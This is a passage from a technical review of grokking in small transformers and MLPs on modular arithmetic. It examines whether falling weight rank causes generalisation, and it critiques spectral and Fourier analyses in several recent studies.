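The claim that rank falls across all matrices needs qualifying for attention. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, the query and key matrices end with 99% of their energy in just four directions, but the query matrix does so even in the runs that never grok. The cause is the layout of the task. The input is a, b and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Write x₌ for the vector at that position and xᵢ for the vector at position i. An attention head weights position i according to

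(W_Q x₌) · (W_K xᵢ)

where W_Q and W_K are its query and key matrices. Since x₌ is the same for every question, each head has a single query vector. The gradient for W_Q is then always some vector times x₌ᵀ, and the gradient for W_K is always the query vector times some other vector's transpose. Both have rank one, which gives four directions for four heads.

The key matrices of the three runs with a weight decay of 0.1 are an exception, with 18–19 directions. About 8% of their initial weights remained at the end of training, enough to raise the count. The value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, show the opposite pattern. By the same energy measure, they keep about 24 of 32 possible directions after grokking, compared with 30–31 in networks that have only memorised. A loss of rank in query and key matrices is therefore weak evidence about grokking, at least in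 this architecture.

Xu proposed an explanation of grokking based on the query and key matrices. In the 12 single-task runs that grokked, the two largest singular values first became nearly equal, with a gap of 0.002–0.02. The gap then grew 15–25 times larger, and test accuracy rose. In one run on addition, the two values were closest at step 1,700, one was clearly dominant by step 2,800, and the network grokked at step 3,100.

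Because of the near-equality, the leading singular directions can rotate freely. Xu says this makes the network's internal representation unstable, but the rotation need not affect what the network does. For example, swapping the entries of a diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 1 turns its leading direction by 90 degrees but changes each diagonal entry by only 0.01.

The near-equality of the two largest singular values may also need no special explanation. In a random 128 × 128 matrix, they typically differ by only 2–3%. Weight decay shrinks both values, and the gap between them, by the same factor. At Xu's settings, decay shrinks the initial weights to 18% of their original size by step 1,700. If the largest singular value starts at between 1 and 2, decay alone would reduce the gap to roughly 0.005–0.009, well inside the range Xu measured. Dividing the gap by the largest singular value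 would remove this effect.

The later growth of the gap must come from learning, since decay only shrinks it. But Xu's comparison runs had no weight decay, so their random initial weights persisted and would have made a learned direction harder to see. Runs on the two operations that failed to grok even with weight decay would make a better comparison. Xu also cites a 40-fold decline in the gap between the second and third values as evidence about the attention matrices, but that decline was measured in a matrix built from the ten latest parameter updates.

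Grokked networks could use nearly all the directions of their matrices even if one direction dominates. Suppose a 128 × 128 matrix has one singular value of 10 and 127 of 1. The largest accounts for only 44% of the energy, and reaching 90% takes 106 directions.

### Why the studies disagree

Mehendale and Chopra's transformers need about 8–13 directions in each of the four main matrices. This conflicts directly with Xu's three-task models, which generally need 80–100 or more. The experiments differ in many ways, and Xu's single-task models share features with both sets of models.

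| | Mehendale and Chopra | Xu, single-task | Xu, three-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights analysed | Trained weights | Trained weights | Weight change ΔW |
| Truncation | One matrix at a time | None | Whole body at once |
| Tasks per network | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Layers | 1 | 2 | 2 or more |
| Finding | 8–13 directions | One direction dominates in query and key matrices | 80–100 directions or more |

The disagreement could come entirely from whether a paper measures trained weights or ΔW, as explained earlier. By the time Mehendale and Chopra's transformers grok, less than 0.2% of their initial weights remain, so their weight changes would be nearly full-rank too.

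Truncating all the matrices together changes the outputs more than truncating one at a time, because the errors accumulate. If 12 matrices each added an independent error of 10% to the outputs, the total would be about √12 × 10%, or 35%. This accumulation could raise the number of directions needed, but it probably can't account for failure at rank 64. In Mehendale and Chopra's grokked matrices, 99% of the energy lies in at most about 30 directions on average, so truncating them all to rank 64 would remove very little. Yunis also removed the weaker half of the singular directions from every matrix except the last in several larger networks that did not grok, and performance stayed close to that of the full models.

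Learning three tasks should take more directions than learning one, since the tasks may not be able to share waves. Multiplication modulo 97, for instance, becomes addition only when each nonzero number is written as a power of 5, so its waves run through the exponents rather than the numbers. If each task used its own four or so frequencies, the embedding would need about 24 directions and the feed-forward input matrix about 3 × 13 = 39. These rough estimates are well below 80–100, though a network might use more frequencies when it learns several tasks.

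The evidence on depth and data is indirect. The digit classifier lost rank despite having 12 layers, so depth doesn't always prevent rank loss, but its task and architecture both differ from Xu's. Xu's single-task networks trained on 50% of the pairs, and Mehendale and Chopra's trained on 30%. A larger training set seems unlikely to cause high rank, because the one-layer transformer of Yunis and colleagues reached low rank with 90% of the pairs.

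None of these experiments tests layer normalisation separately. It rescales the vectors inside a network to a standard size, and Xu's single-task models use it but Mehendale and Chopra's transformer doesn't. This difference could affect truncation. In a network that normalises the input to every layer, shrinking the embedding and all the matrices that feed into later layers by a common factor leaves the answers almost unchanged, so weight decay can make those matrices very small without raising the loss. If Xu's three-task models normalise inputs this way, the random weights that return when ΔW is truncated would be large compared with the learned ones. Adding layer normalisation to the one-layer transformer, then truncating both its trained weights and its weight changes, would show how much of the disagreement comes from layer normalisation and how much from the choice of what to truncate.

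## Does the loss of rank cause grokking?

The loss of rank probably doesn't start grokking. In one-layer transformers, the main fall in rank begins after test accuracy has started to rise. Forcing a matrix in these models to have low rank in advance either makes no clear difference or hinders grokking. Weight decay promotes both low rank and generalisation in these transformers, but in simpler networks it can speed up grokking without lowering rank.

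### Why low rank could be the cause

Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup phase to weight decay, which favours the circular algorithm because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Varma and colleagues (2023) extended this idea into a general account of grokking based on circuit efficiency, the size of a circuit's outputs relative to the size of its weights. The memorising circuit forms quickly, while the generalising circuit forms slowly but is more efficient. Once both exist, weight decay favours the generalising circuit, and test accuracy rises.

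This account concerns the size of the weights, not their rank. Suppose two matrices solve a task equally well, one with a single nonzero singular value of 3 and the other with four nonzero singular values of 1. Weight decay applied directly to the matrix penalises the sum of the squared singular values, which is 9 for the rank-one matrix and 4 for the rank-four matrix, so it favours the higher rank.

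Weight decay instead favours the rank-one matrix if the network computes W as a product, W = AB, and the decay acts on A and B. The smallest possible value of ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² is twice the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values. This minimum is 6 for the rank-one matrix and 8 for the rank-four matrix. Transformers contain such products, including the product of attention's value and output matrices, so weight decay can favour low rank in them.

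In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) make a broader argument based on complexity. They simplify a network as far as they can while keeping its training loss within a set tolerance of the original's, by replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations where this saves space and rounding the remaining numbers. They then compress the result with an ordinary file compressor, and the file size gives an upper limit on the network's complexity. In transformers learning arithmetic modulo 113, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Without regularisation, complexity usually stayed high and the networks never generalised.

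Statistical theory gives a reason to expect simple networks to generalise. If K is the length of the shortest description of a network and n is the number of training examples, then with high probability, and leaving out two smaller terms,

test error ≤ training error + √(K/2n)

None of the networks in the study compressed far enough for this bound to guarantee anything. Even a useful bound would show only that a simple network generalises, not that becoming simple set off the transition. DeMoss and colleagues suggest that it did when they call the change in complexity "the central mechanism driving the grokking phenomenon".

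They also trained networks with a penalty on the entropy of the singular values, which is the logarithm of the effective rank, and write that their method causes grokking. But the method also adds random noise to the weights and uses weight decay. Their evidence is that regularised networks grokked and unregularised ones did not, which doesn't show whether the penalty, the noise or the weight decay was responsible. Training with the noise and weight decay but without the entropy penalty would isolate the effect of low rank.

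### Which comes first?

Rank and accuracy both change over thousands of steps, so which one seems to change first depends on which points of the two curves are compared. Mehendale and Chopra compared the onset of grokking with the step at which the effective rank of the transformer's feed-forward input matrix fell fastest. They ignored the first 4,000 steps, when the decay of the initial weights lowers the rank of every network.

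In the 29 transformers that grokked, rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset of grokking on average, and the correlation between the two times was 0.99. All the networks memorised their training data almost at once but grokked at very different times, so the fall does not follow memorisation after a fixed delay. The result also held in the 15 runs trained only after this measure was chosen, with an average lag of 850 steps. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank fell by 60% in networks that grokked and by 15–23% in the seven that only memorised.

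However, rank began to fall about 1,900 steps before onset on average, when test accuracy was around 34%, and 37% of the fall had happened by onset. In 28 of the 29 runs, accuracy had already passed 10% when the fall began. This is evidence against the loss of rank starting the rise in accuracy, but it could still contribute to the later part of the rise. Falling output rank could also contribute to that part, since most of its fall comes before onset.

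Rank early in training did not distinguish the networks that would later grok. At step 5,000, before any network had generalised, about 74 directions held 99% of the energy in the feed-forward input matrix of the 29 networks that later grokked. The figure was 75 directions for the one network with the same weight decay that never grokked.

A correlation of 0.99 doesn't establish that either event causes the other, because both could result from a change in the balance between the generalising and memorising parts of the network. For example, suppose a matrix has two directions that carry the general solution, each with a singular value of 5, and 30 that carry memorised answers, each with a singular value of 1. Its effective rank is about 27. This drops to 6.4 if either the memorising values shrink to 0.1 or the generalising values grow to 50, while the others stay the same. In both cases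 the memorised answers interfere less with the general solution, so accuracy should rise as rank falls, even though the lower rank doesn't cause the improvement.

The order is clearer in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP. With squared-error loss, its effective rank began to fall about 6,400 steps after onset on average, and 99% of the fall came after onset. Rank fell after onset in all 45 runs, which covered addition modulo 97 and 113 and multiplication modulo 97.

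This late fall depends on the effective learning rate that AdamW's small constant sets. To check that the learning rate matters and not AdamW itself, three runs were continued from step 20,000 with different optimisers. Neither AdamW nor plain gradient descent produced the late fall at an effective learning rate of 1,000, but gradient descent with momentum reproduced it at 100,000. Test accuracy stayed at 100% in every continuation, so the optimiser's settings can switch the late loss of rank on or off without affecting generalisation.

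Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, instead measures when the embedding's effective rank first settles near its final level after onset. In MLPs learning modular arithmetic, this happened at least 10,000 steps after onset. In one set-up, the effective rank was about 48 at onset and eventually fell to 12.

The lag Truong reports is compatible with the finding by Yunis and colleagues that rank and held-out loss fall together, although Truong presents it as a correction. A fall in rank that begins around the transition can take a long time to finish. The measure also can't come before onset, by definition, so finding a lag in every architecture is less informative than it seems.

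The share of the fall in rank that is complete by onset is more useful. It was 87% in a transformer without layer normalisation, 66% in an MLP, and only 25% when Truong added layer normalisation to the transformer and changed nothing else. The 87% is close to the 78% for the embedding of Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, which includes the decay of the initial weights. Because the normalised transformer generalised after only a quarter of its eventual loss of rank, most of that loss was unnecessary for generalising, although the part before onset may have mattered.

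Lei and Zenglin Xu (2026) use the network's Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, to describe grokking as construction followed by compression. Mehendale and Chopra consider their timing results consistent with that order.

### Imposing low rank in advance

Timing can rule out some causes, but an intervention is a more direct test. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of one matrix in a transformer from the start of training by writing it as a product, W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W cannot exceed r. If low rank drives grokking, this limit should make grokking start earlier, as long as r is large enough for the network to represent the solution.

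Writing the matrix as a product changes training even when its rank isn't capped, so the appropriate control is a product with r = 128, which allows full rank. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, that grokked and their mean onset. With an unfactorised matrix, all five runs grokked, at about step 10,500.

| Largest rank allowed | Feed-forward input: grokked | Mean onset | Embedding: grokked | Mean onset |
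|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (r = 128) | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,300 | 4 | 16,300 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,400 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | – |

The trained feed-forward input matrix needs only about 13 directions, so rank caps of 32, 24 and 16 are all high enough to allow the solution. None lowered the mean onset, and the tighter caps made grokking less reliable. But the experiment could have missed a moderate speed-up, because onsets vary by thousands of steps between runs. With five runs in each group, the standard error of the difference in mean onset between a cap of 32 and no cap is about 3,000 steps.

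Capping the embedding did more harm, as 15 of the 20 capped runs failed to grok. The four runs that grokked at a cap of 24 did so earlier on average than the five control runs, but this average leaves out the fifth run, which failed. If that run would have needed at least 25,000 steps, the length of the main transformer runs, the mean for all five would be at least the control's 18,050. Oddly, four runs grokked at a cap of 24 and only one at a cap of 32. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time.

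These results count against the idea that starting with low rank helps, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of losing rank partway through training. A network may need spare directions to represent many frequencies before it settles on a few. If so, a cap could interfere with that process even if a later loss of rank would help. This could be tested by imposing the cap about 2,000 steps before the usual onset, when the circular algorithm is well on its way to forming.

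In the MLP, comparing a rank-capped network with an ordinary one is misleading, because writing the first layer as a product speeds up grokking even without a cap. The MLP grokked at about step 12,500 with an ordinary first layer. With the first layer written as a product and no cap on its rank, it grokked at step 1,670, more than seven times sooner. With a cap of 32, it grokked at step 4,130, which is three times sooner than the ordinary network but two and a half times later than the uncapped product. Caps of 16 or less prevented grokking within 100,000 steps.

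The uncapped product, which generalised fastest in this experiment, also reached its highest effective rank as it grokked. Its effective rank fell to 77 by about step 330, rose to 106 at the onset of grokking, and fell back to 91 by step 8,000.

Mehendale and Chopra also lowered the MLP's rank without factorising it, by adding a small multiple of the first layer's nuclear norm to the loss. The strongest penalty that still allowed the network to learn reduced the effective rank at step 11,500 to 78.5, compared with 115.9 without a penalty, but it delayed the onset of grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. This network's effective rank was also higher at the end of training, at about 101, than before it grokked.

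A delay in the MLP is limited evidence, as they acknowledge for its rank caps, because the MLP's solution uses most of its directions, so removing directions interferes with the solution itself. The nuclear-norm penalty has the same problem. Applying it to the transformer, whose solution uses few directions, would be a fairer test.

None of these experiments directly controls the dimension of the network's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) distinguishes the entropy of the activations' spectrum from the entropy of the weights' singular values, and its experiments intervene on the activations. Researchers have reported that the dimension of activations falls before onset and that regularising it can greatly accelerate grokking. The dimension can fall without the weights becoming low-rank.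 If the inputs to a full-rank 128 × 128 matrix span only two dimensions, so do its outputs. Low-dimensional activations might therefore help to cause grokking even if low-rank weights don't.

### Changing how fast each direction learns

Factorising a matrix changes how quickly its directions learn. In the simplest case, a single weight w is the product of two numbers, a and b, that both equal √w. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to w, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by approximately

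−ηg(a² + b²) = −2wηg

An ordinary weight would change by −ηg. Factorising therefore makes a weight of 4 change eight times as fast and a weight of 0.01 fifty times as slowly. In a matrix, directions that are already strong grow faster than weak ones, which creates a bias towards low rank even without a cap on the rank. AdamW rescales the updates, so the effect in the networks above will differ in detail.

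As shown earlier, weight decay on the two factors also penalises the nuclear norm of their product. Mehendale and Chopra suggest that this penalty is negligible in the MLP, where weight decay is 0.01, but strong in the transformer, where it is 1.0. This could explain why factorising sped up grokking in the MLP but slowed it in the transformer. If so, extra pressure towards low rank delayed grokking in the transformer. Training factorised transformers with weaker decay on the factors would test this explanation.

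Two other methods shorten the delay by changing how a network learns along its singular directions. *Decomposed Learning* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams) represents a weight matrix as the product of three matrices, UΣVᵀ, as in singular value decomposition. On modular addition, this reduced the delay considerably and sometimes removed it. This form doesn't limit the matrix's rank, so the result resembles the speed-up from factorising the MLP without a cap on rank. It is therefore weak evidence that low rank drives grokking.

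Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2026), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, rescale the gradient instead of the weights. They replace each layer's gradient, with singular value decomposition USVᵀ, with UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes all the singular values equal to 1. On addition and multiplication modulo 79, 97 and 127, two-layer networks trained this way generalised after a few epochs (passes through the training data), while those trained with plain gradient descent went through a long plateau.

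Equalising the gradient's singular values raises the effective rank of each update. For example, a gradient with singular values of 10 and 0.1 has an effective rank of about 1.06, and equalising them raises it to 2. The weights might still end up with low rank, but the method does not push them there directly. The exact spectrum may not matter much, since dividing each column of the gradient by its length also made networks grok much sooner.

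Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob attribute the delay to directions that learn slowly. Their simplest model has two weights, one for a high-variance feature and one for a feature with a small variance ε. The correct answer depends only on the high-variance feature, and gradient descent soon learns enough about it to classify the training data perfectly. But the initial weight on the low-variance feature shrinks slowly, by a factor of 1 − ηε per step. Until that weight is close to zero, the model misclassifies test points near the boundary.

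With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the irrelevant weight takes about 46,000 steps to shrink to 1% of its starting value. If both directions learn at the same speed, the weight is multiplied by 1 − η at each step and reaches 1% in 44 steps. In this example, the training and test points come from different distributions, but the same paper finds a delay of the same order when the distributions match.

The model uses no weight decay, and its two weights form a single vector, so no matrix could lose rank. Delayed generalisation can therefore arise from differences in learning speed alone. It is less clear whether this also explains grokking in transformers. This is because the modular arithmetic experiments compare the method with plain gradient descent, while most of the transformers discussed here use AdamW, which already rescales the gradient for each weight.

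### Does weight decay cause both?

Weight decay could cause both low rank and generalisation without either causing the other. The transformer results fit this fairly well. Among the networks trained on 30% of the pairs, those with weaker or no weight decay did not generalise within their training budgets and kept a higher rank than those that grokked.

Still, weight decay alone doesn't determine when rank falls. The 29 transformers that grokked all had the same weight decay, but each lost rank around its own transition. Weight decay isn't always necessary either, as Yunis and colleagues showed with their run on 90% of the pairs.

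In the MLP, weight decay had little effect on whether or when the network generalised under squared-error loss. Under cross-entropy loss, stronger decay made the network grok more than four times sooner but left it with a higher rank. This would be hard to explain if weight decay worked mainly by lowering the rank of the weights.

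## How do the leading directions of training relate to the functions a network computes?

Training can move a network's weights far without changing what the network computes, while a much smaller move in another direction can change it completely. The leading directions of training therefore match the main changes in function only under special conditions, which some linear networks meet. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) studied networks that had grokked modular arithmetic and found that nudging the weights along the leading directions of recent updates changes the network's internal state in wave patterns that suit the task. But Xu did not check whether random directions produce the same patterns.

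### How weight changes become output changes

List the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs as one long vector, f(θ). If the parameters θ move by a small amount v, then

f(θ + v) ≈ f(θ) + Jv

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one parameter.

J, which maps changes in the weights to changes in the outputs, stretches some directions and shrinks others. Take a network with two parameters, where moving the first by 1 changes the outputs by 0.1, and moving the second by 1 changes them by 10 in a perpendicular direction. If training moves the first parameter by 10 and the second by 1, the first accounts for 99% of the squared distance in weight space, but the second accounts for 99% of the squared change in the outputs. The components of the weight path match those of the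 output path, and account for the same shares of the squared change, only if J stretches every direction in the weight path equally and keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular.

J also sends some directions to zero. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, its function depends only on their product. If both weights equal 2, raising both by 0.1 changes the product from 4 to 4.41, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 changes it to 3.99. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, point out that multiplying a by any constant and dividing b by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. Such movement can make up a large component of the trajectory without affecting the function.

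Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) note in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* that J changes during training. The outputs can therefore span many dimensions even when the weights stay within a few. For example, a network with a single weight w, whose outputs on three inputs are w, w² and w³, can only move along a line in weight space, but its outputs trace a curve that spans three dimensions.

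There is even a reason to expect leading directions to matter less than others. When a network fits its targets exactly under squared-error loss, the curvature of the loss along v is proportional to ‖Jv‖², so moving along a flat direction barely changes the training outputs. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) derives an approximate rule in which the size of the updates along a direction is proportional to the gradient along it divided by the square root of the curvature. With equal gradients, training would move ten times as far along a direction with a curvature of 1 as along one with a curvature of 100. But J stretches the flatter direction only a tenth as much, so both would change the outputs equally. Under this rule, a direction can lead the updates because moving along it barely changes the outputs. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Xu assumes that the dominant updates follow the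 directions of highest curvature.

### Linear networks, where the directions match

Weights and function match exactly in the case that Saxe and colleagues solved. Their linear network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and targets into modes, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength s.

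If the starting weights line up with these modes, each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer and never interacts with the others. Let a be the strength of its connection into the hidden layer and b the strength of its connection out. Gradient descent changes them according to

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. When a and b start equal, their product p = ab grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at s. It takes

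(τ/2s) ln((s − p₀)/p₀)

steps to reach half of s from a starting value of p₀.

For example, suppose the task has two modes with strengths of 4 and 1, both products start at 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.001. The network half-learns the first mode by about step 750 and the second by about step 2,300. Moving the weights along the first mode's direction changes only the first input-output pattern, so each direction of learning corresponds to one function.

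In the first mode, a and b each grow from 0.1 to 2, and in the second, from 0.1 to 1. The first mode accounts for 82% of the squared distance the weights move but 94% of the squared change in the function, because J stretches stronger modes more.

Principal component analysis of the weights would not recover the two modes either. If most checkpoints come after the network has learned both modes, the first uncentred component points from the initial weights towards the final weights, about 25 degrees away from the first mode. A trajectory component can therefore mix functions even when the underlying directions match perfectly.

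Saxe and colleagues found that their solution also closely approximates training from small random weights. A network with a nonlinearity behaved similarly on one task, though they caution that this probably depends on the task. The exact result shows how the leading directions of training could match the functions a network computes. But no linear network can learn modular addition, so the result doesn't establish that such a match exists in grokking networks.

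### Following predictions instead of weights

Since weights are an unreliable guide to function, another option is to analyse directly how a network's predictions change during training. Mao and colleagues trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation and random seed. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 sets of predictions on the same 50,000 images. They measured the distance between every pair of sets and looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved those distances.

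Three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure and 50 preserved 98%, as measured by explained stress, which favours the largest eigenvalues because it squares them before adding them up. By a calculation like the earlier one for random walks, a single centred random walk would score 92% in three dimensions with ordinary distances, so a high score for one path is unremarkable. But 2,296 independent random walks from a common starting point would score less than 0.1%, so the striking result is that thousands of different networks share the same few dimensions.

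Networks with different architectures have different weight spaces, so their weights cannot be compared directly. For networks that differed only in their initial weights, Mao and colleagues found that a few principal components could not explain all the weight paths together, and that the variance these components explained fell in proportion to the number of initialisations. The networks made similar predictions at similar stages of training but reached them through unrelated directions in weight space.

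Part of this agreement arises because networks usually start by giving every class about the same probability, and successful training takes them all towards the correct labels. Ten dimensions also captured 87% of the stress when the inputs were random noise without dominant directions and an untrained network supplied the labels, so the low dimension doesn't require structured data. Mao and colleagues attribute the result to both the common starting point and the structure of typical datasets.

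*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) analyzes linear regression, where J is constant and equals the table of inputs. The prediction errors split into independent directions, and each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along direction i by 1 − αλᵢ, where α is the learning rate and λᵢ is an eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix. With α = 0.5 and eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, ten steps remove 99.9%, 40% and 5% of the error along the three directions. After 300 steps, the error along the third direction has fallen by 78%, so the path gains dimensions as training continues. The path's dimension also depends on how quickly the eigenvalues decrease from largest to smallest and on how large the target weights are compared with the initial ones.

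This model also shows why predictions can look simpler than weights. If the weights moved equally far along these three directions, each direction would account for a third of the squared distance in weight space. But J scales movement along each direction in proportion to √λᵢ, so the first would account for 90% of the squared change in the predictions.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the predictions of two-layer transformers during grokking on modular addition. At each step, they recorded the log-probability of the correct answer for 100 training examples and summarised these values by 19 quantiles. They then tested how well a low-rank linear rule described the quantiles' movement over a short window. The rule's error rose around the time the network generalised.

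The error is less reliable as a warning signal. In new runs, an alarm based on it went off before grokking in four of the five networks that grokked, typically about 1,070 steps ahead, but it also went off in six of the 12 networks that did not grok. Wang and colleagues report that the same rule, on another set of seeds, produced almost no alarms and missed every network that grokked.

### How Xu finds the spectral edge

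Xu combines the two approaches by taking directions from the weights and examining how they affect the network's internal state. The networks are the two-layer, single-task transformers described earlier, trained with a weight decay of 1.0. The analysis starts with updates, the changes in the weights from one step to the next, and covers only the 131,072 attention weights.

At each point in training, Xu takes the 20 most recent updates, δ₁ to δ₂₀, and computes the dot product of every pair. These form a 20 × 20 table called the Gram matrix:

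Gᵢⱼ = δᵢ · δⱼ

Each eigenvalue of the updates' Gram matrix is the sum of their squared movements along one principal direction. For example, the updates (5, 1) and (5, −1) give a Gram matrix with 26 on the diagonal and 24 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 50 and 2, the sums for the first axis (25 + 25) and the second (1 + 1). Xu places the spectral edge where the ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues is largest, with a weighting that favours directions carrying more of the movement. The directions above the edge are called the edge directions and written v₁, v₂ and so on.

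These directions describe recent movement, whereas a trajectory component describes the whole path. The shares expected by chance also differ, because updates do not accumulate as displacements do. Twenty independent random updates in so many dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so each direction would hold about 5% of the squared length. But if each update is a single training step, AdamW's usual momentum of 0.9 would make the updates overlap even with random gradients, and the first direction would hold about 56%. A dominant direction is therefore not enough to show that learning has a preferred direction.

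Xu reports that the edge distinguishes networks that grok from those that don't. The difference between the second and third eigenvalues fell 15- to 110-fold in all 12 grokking runs, but only one of 24 comparison runs had a similar decline. Xu interprets the decline as the top two directions separating from the rest. Taken literally, though, a smaller difference means that the second and third eigenvalues are closer together. Shorter updates could also explain the decline. Eigenvalues scale with the square of the update length, so updates 4 to 10 times shorter would produce all of it with no change in their pattern. Updates might well become shorter once a network has solved its task. The ratio of the two eigenvalues would distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on update length.

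### From a direction to a functional mode

To find out what an edge direction does, Xu moves the attention weights along it by 0.5% of their total length. For every pair of numbers a and b, Xu records Δh, the resulting change in the internal state after the last layer at the first position of the input. The perturbation response is the squared length of this change:

f(a, b) = ‖Δh(a, b)‖²

Xu calls this pattern over inputs a functional mode when it has structure related to the task. The pattern measures changes in the internal state, some of which might not affect the network's output.

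For addition, Xu averages f over all pairs with the same sum modulo 97, which leaves 97 numbers. Fourier analysis splits their variation into waves of 48 frequencies. The Fourier concentration F is the share of total power in the strongest wave. If all waves were equally strong, F would be about 0.021. The table shows the results after grokking for the top three directions, which Xu treats as the edge, and for the next two.

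| Direction | Strongest frequency | F |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 26 | 0.33 |
| v₂ | 26 | 0.16 |
| v₃ | 25 | 0.40 |
| v₄ | 8 | 0.18 |
| v₅ | 26 | 0.12 |

Xu emphasises that 0.40 is 19 times the baseline, which is the average share. But F is the largest of 48 shares, so it would be well above that average even in pure noise. For 97 independent random numbers, F would average about 0.09 and exceed 0.14 about one time in 20. The directions v₁ and v₃ are still clearly concentrated, at about four times this chance level. v₂ scores lower than v₄, which lies below the edge.

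The frequencies also agree less closely than they appear to. The waves at frequencies 25 and 26 are completely uncorrelated over all 97 sums, although Xu describes them as a single mode. Neighbouring frequencies have no special relation in this algorithm, which works equally well with widely separated ones. The directions v₁ and v₃ do have something in common, since both frequencies are among the three strongest for each. During the grokking transition, v₁ peaked at 25 instead of 26, at about 33 times the uniform level.

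For multiplication, the natural index is the discrete logarithm described earlier, which is each number's exponent as a power of 5. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents: 5 × 25 leaves a remainder of 28, whose exponent is 1 + 2 = 3. When Xu grouped the inputs by their product, v₁ had an F of 0.054. Grouping them by the sum of the exponents raised this to 0.32, and all three edge directions peaked at frequency 29. F rose 2.7-fold on average across the three. For addition, the same regrouping reduced F to 20–30% of its earlier value.

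This contrast is the best evidence that the responses reflect the task, since an artefact of the method would probably not favour addition's waves in one network and multiplication's in the other. But it concerns only the trained networks and does not show that the edge directions are special.

### Would a random direction do the same?

The internal state of a grokked network is built largely from waves at a few key frequencies. Changing the attention weights in almost any direction changes how those waves pass through the network, so the response to a random change might vary at the same frequencies. Xu compares edge directions with lower update directions but not with random ones. For addition, F averages 0.29 for the top three directions and 0.18 for the lower ones, a modest difference. The spectra come from one random seed, so it is hard to tell how reliable this difference is.

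Frequency 25 should be compared with the key frequencies in the embedding of the network under study, because separately trained networks settle on different frequencies. Xu also notes that 25 matches a frequency found by Nanda and colleagues, but their main network added modulo 113.

Squaring the response creates a further difficulty. If Δh is a fixed vector multiplied by cos(wq), where q is the sum of the inputs, then its squared length is proportional to

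cos²(wq) = ½ + ½ cos(2wq)

so the frequency doubles. A peak at 26 could therefore come from a wave with frequency 13. A peak at 25 could come from frequency 36, because doubling gives 72, which is indistinguishable from 25 modulo 97. This doesn't always happen. If Δh also has a large constant part, as in (3 + cos(wq))², 99% of the varying power stays at the original frequency.

Squaring can also hide structure completely. If one coordinate of the response is cos(wq) and another is sin(wq), the response moves around a circle and its length is the same for every input, so F would show no structure. The circular algorithm might produce this kind of response.

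Xu's analysis of individual components helps with the first problem. For the first edge direction, the leading principal component of Δh had an F of 0.67 at frequency 26. A component keeps its sign, unlike a squared length, so if Xu computed its spectrum without squaring, the original response does contain a wave at that frequency. Repeating the check for the other directions would show whether the same is true of them.

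For multiplication, doubling alone cannot explain the peak at frequency 29. The exponents repeat after 96, which is even, so doubling a frequency always gives an even one, and 29 is odd. The peak could still come from two waves whose frequencies add up to 29 or differ by 29, because squaring also produces sums and differences of frequencies.

The same arithmetic may simplify the results for subtraction. The three edge directions peak at frequencies 16, 6 and 32, and their strongest waves together include 6, 10, 16, 32 and 41. Waves at 6 and 16 could account for four of these five, since 32 is twice 16 and 10 is the difference between 16 and 6. Either way, F averages about 0.16 both above and below the edge, which Xu reports as a negative result.

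### A task with no obvious waves

Xu chose the groupings for addition and multiplication from known algebra. The right grouping for x² + y² is less clear, so Xu tried five. None produced an F above about 0.15, which is no better than the lower directions and close to the chance level for a largest share.

Xu then tested whether the network combines addition and multiplication, as in the identity a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab. The test used additive waves, multiplicative waves and their products (cross-terms) to predict Δh. R² is the share of the variation in Δh that the prediction explains.

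| Task | R² with both kinds of waves | R² with cross-terms added |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.18–0.31 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Multiplication | 0.12–0.27 | 0.23–0.37 |
| x² + y² | 0.03–0.04 | 0.15–0.16 |

Cross-terms raise R² by about 0.1 on all three tasks, including the two that need no combination, although Xu concludes that they help specifically on x² + y². The fourfold increase that Xu stresses for x² + y² looks large only because R² starts near zero on that task. Extra predictors can also raise R² by chance. If Xu measured R² on the inputs used for fitting, about 1,000 unrelated predictors would add 0.11 to an ordinary regression on the 9,409 pairs. Adding the same number of random predictors instead of cross-terms would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

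Xu also finds evidence of combination by comparing a network trained only on x² + y² with one that also learned addition and multiplication. The response's additive concentration at frequency 26 was 0.09 in the first network and 0.20 in the second. Xu concludes that the x² + y² task reuses the addition mechanism.
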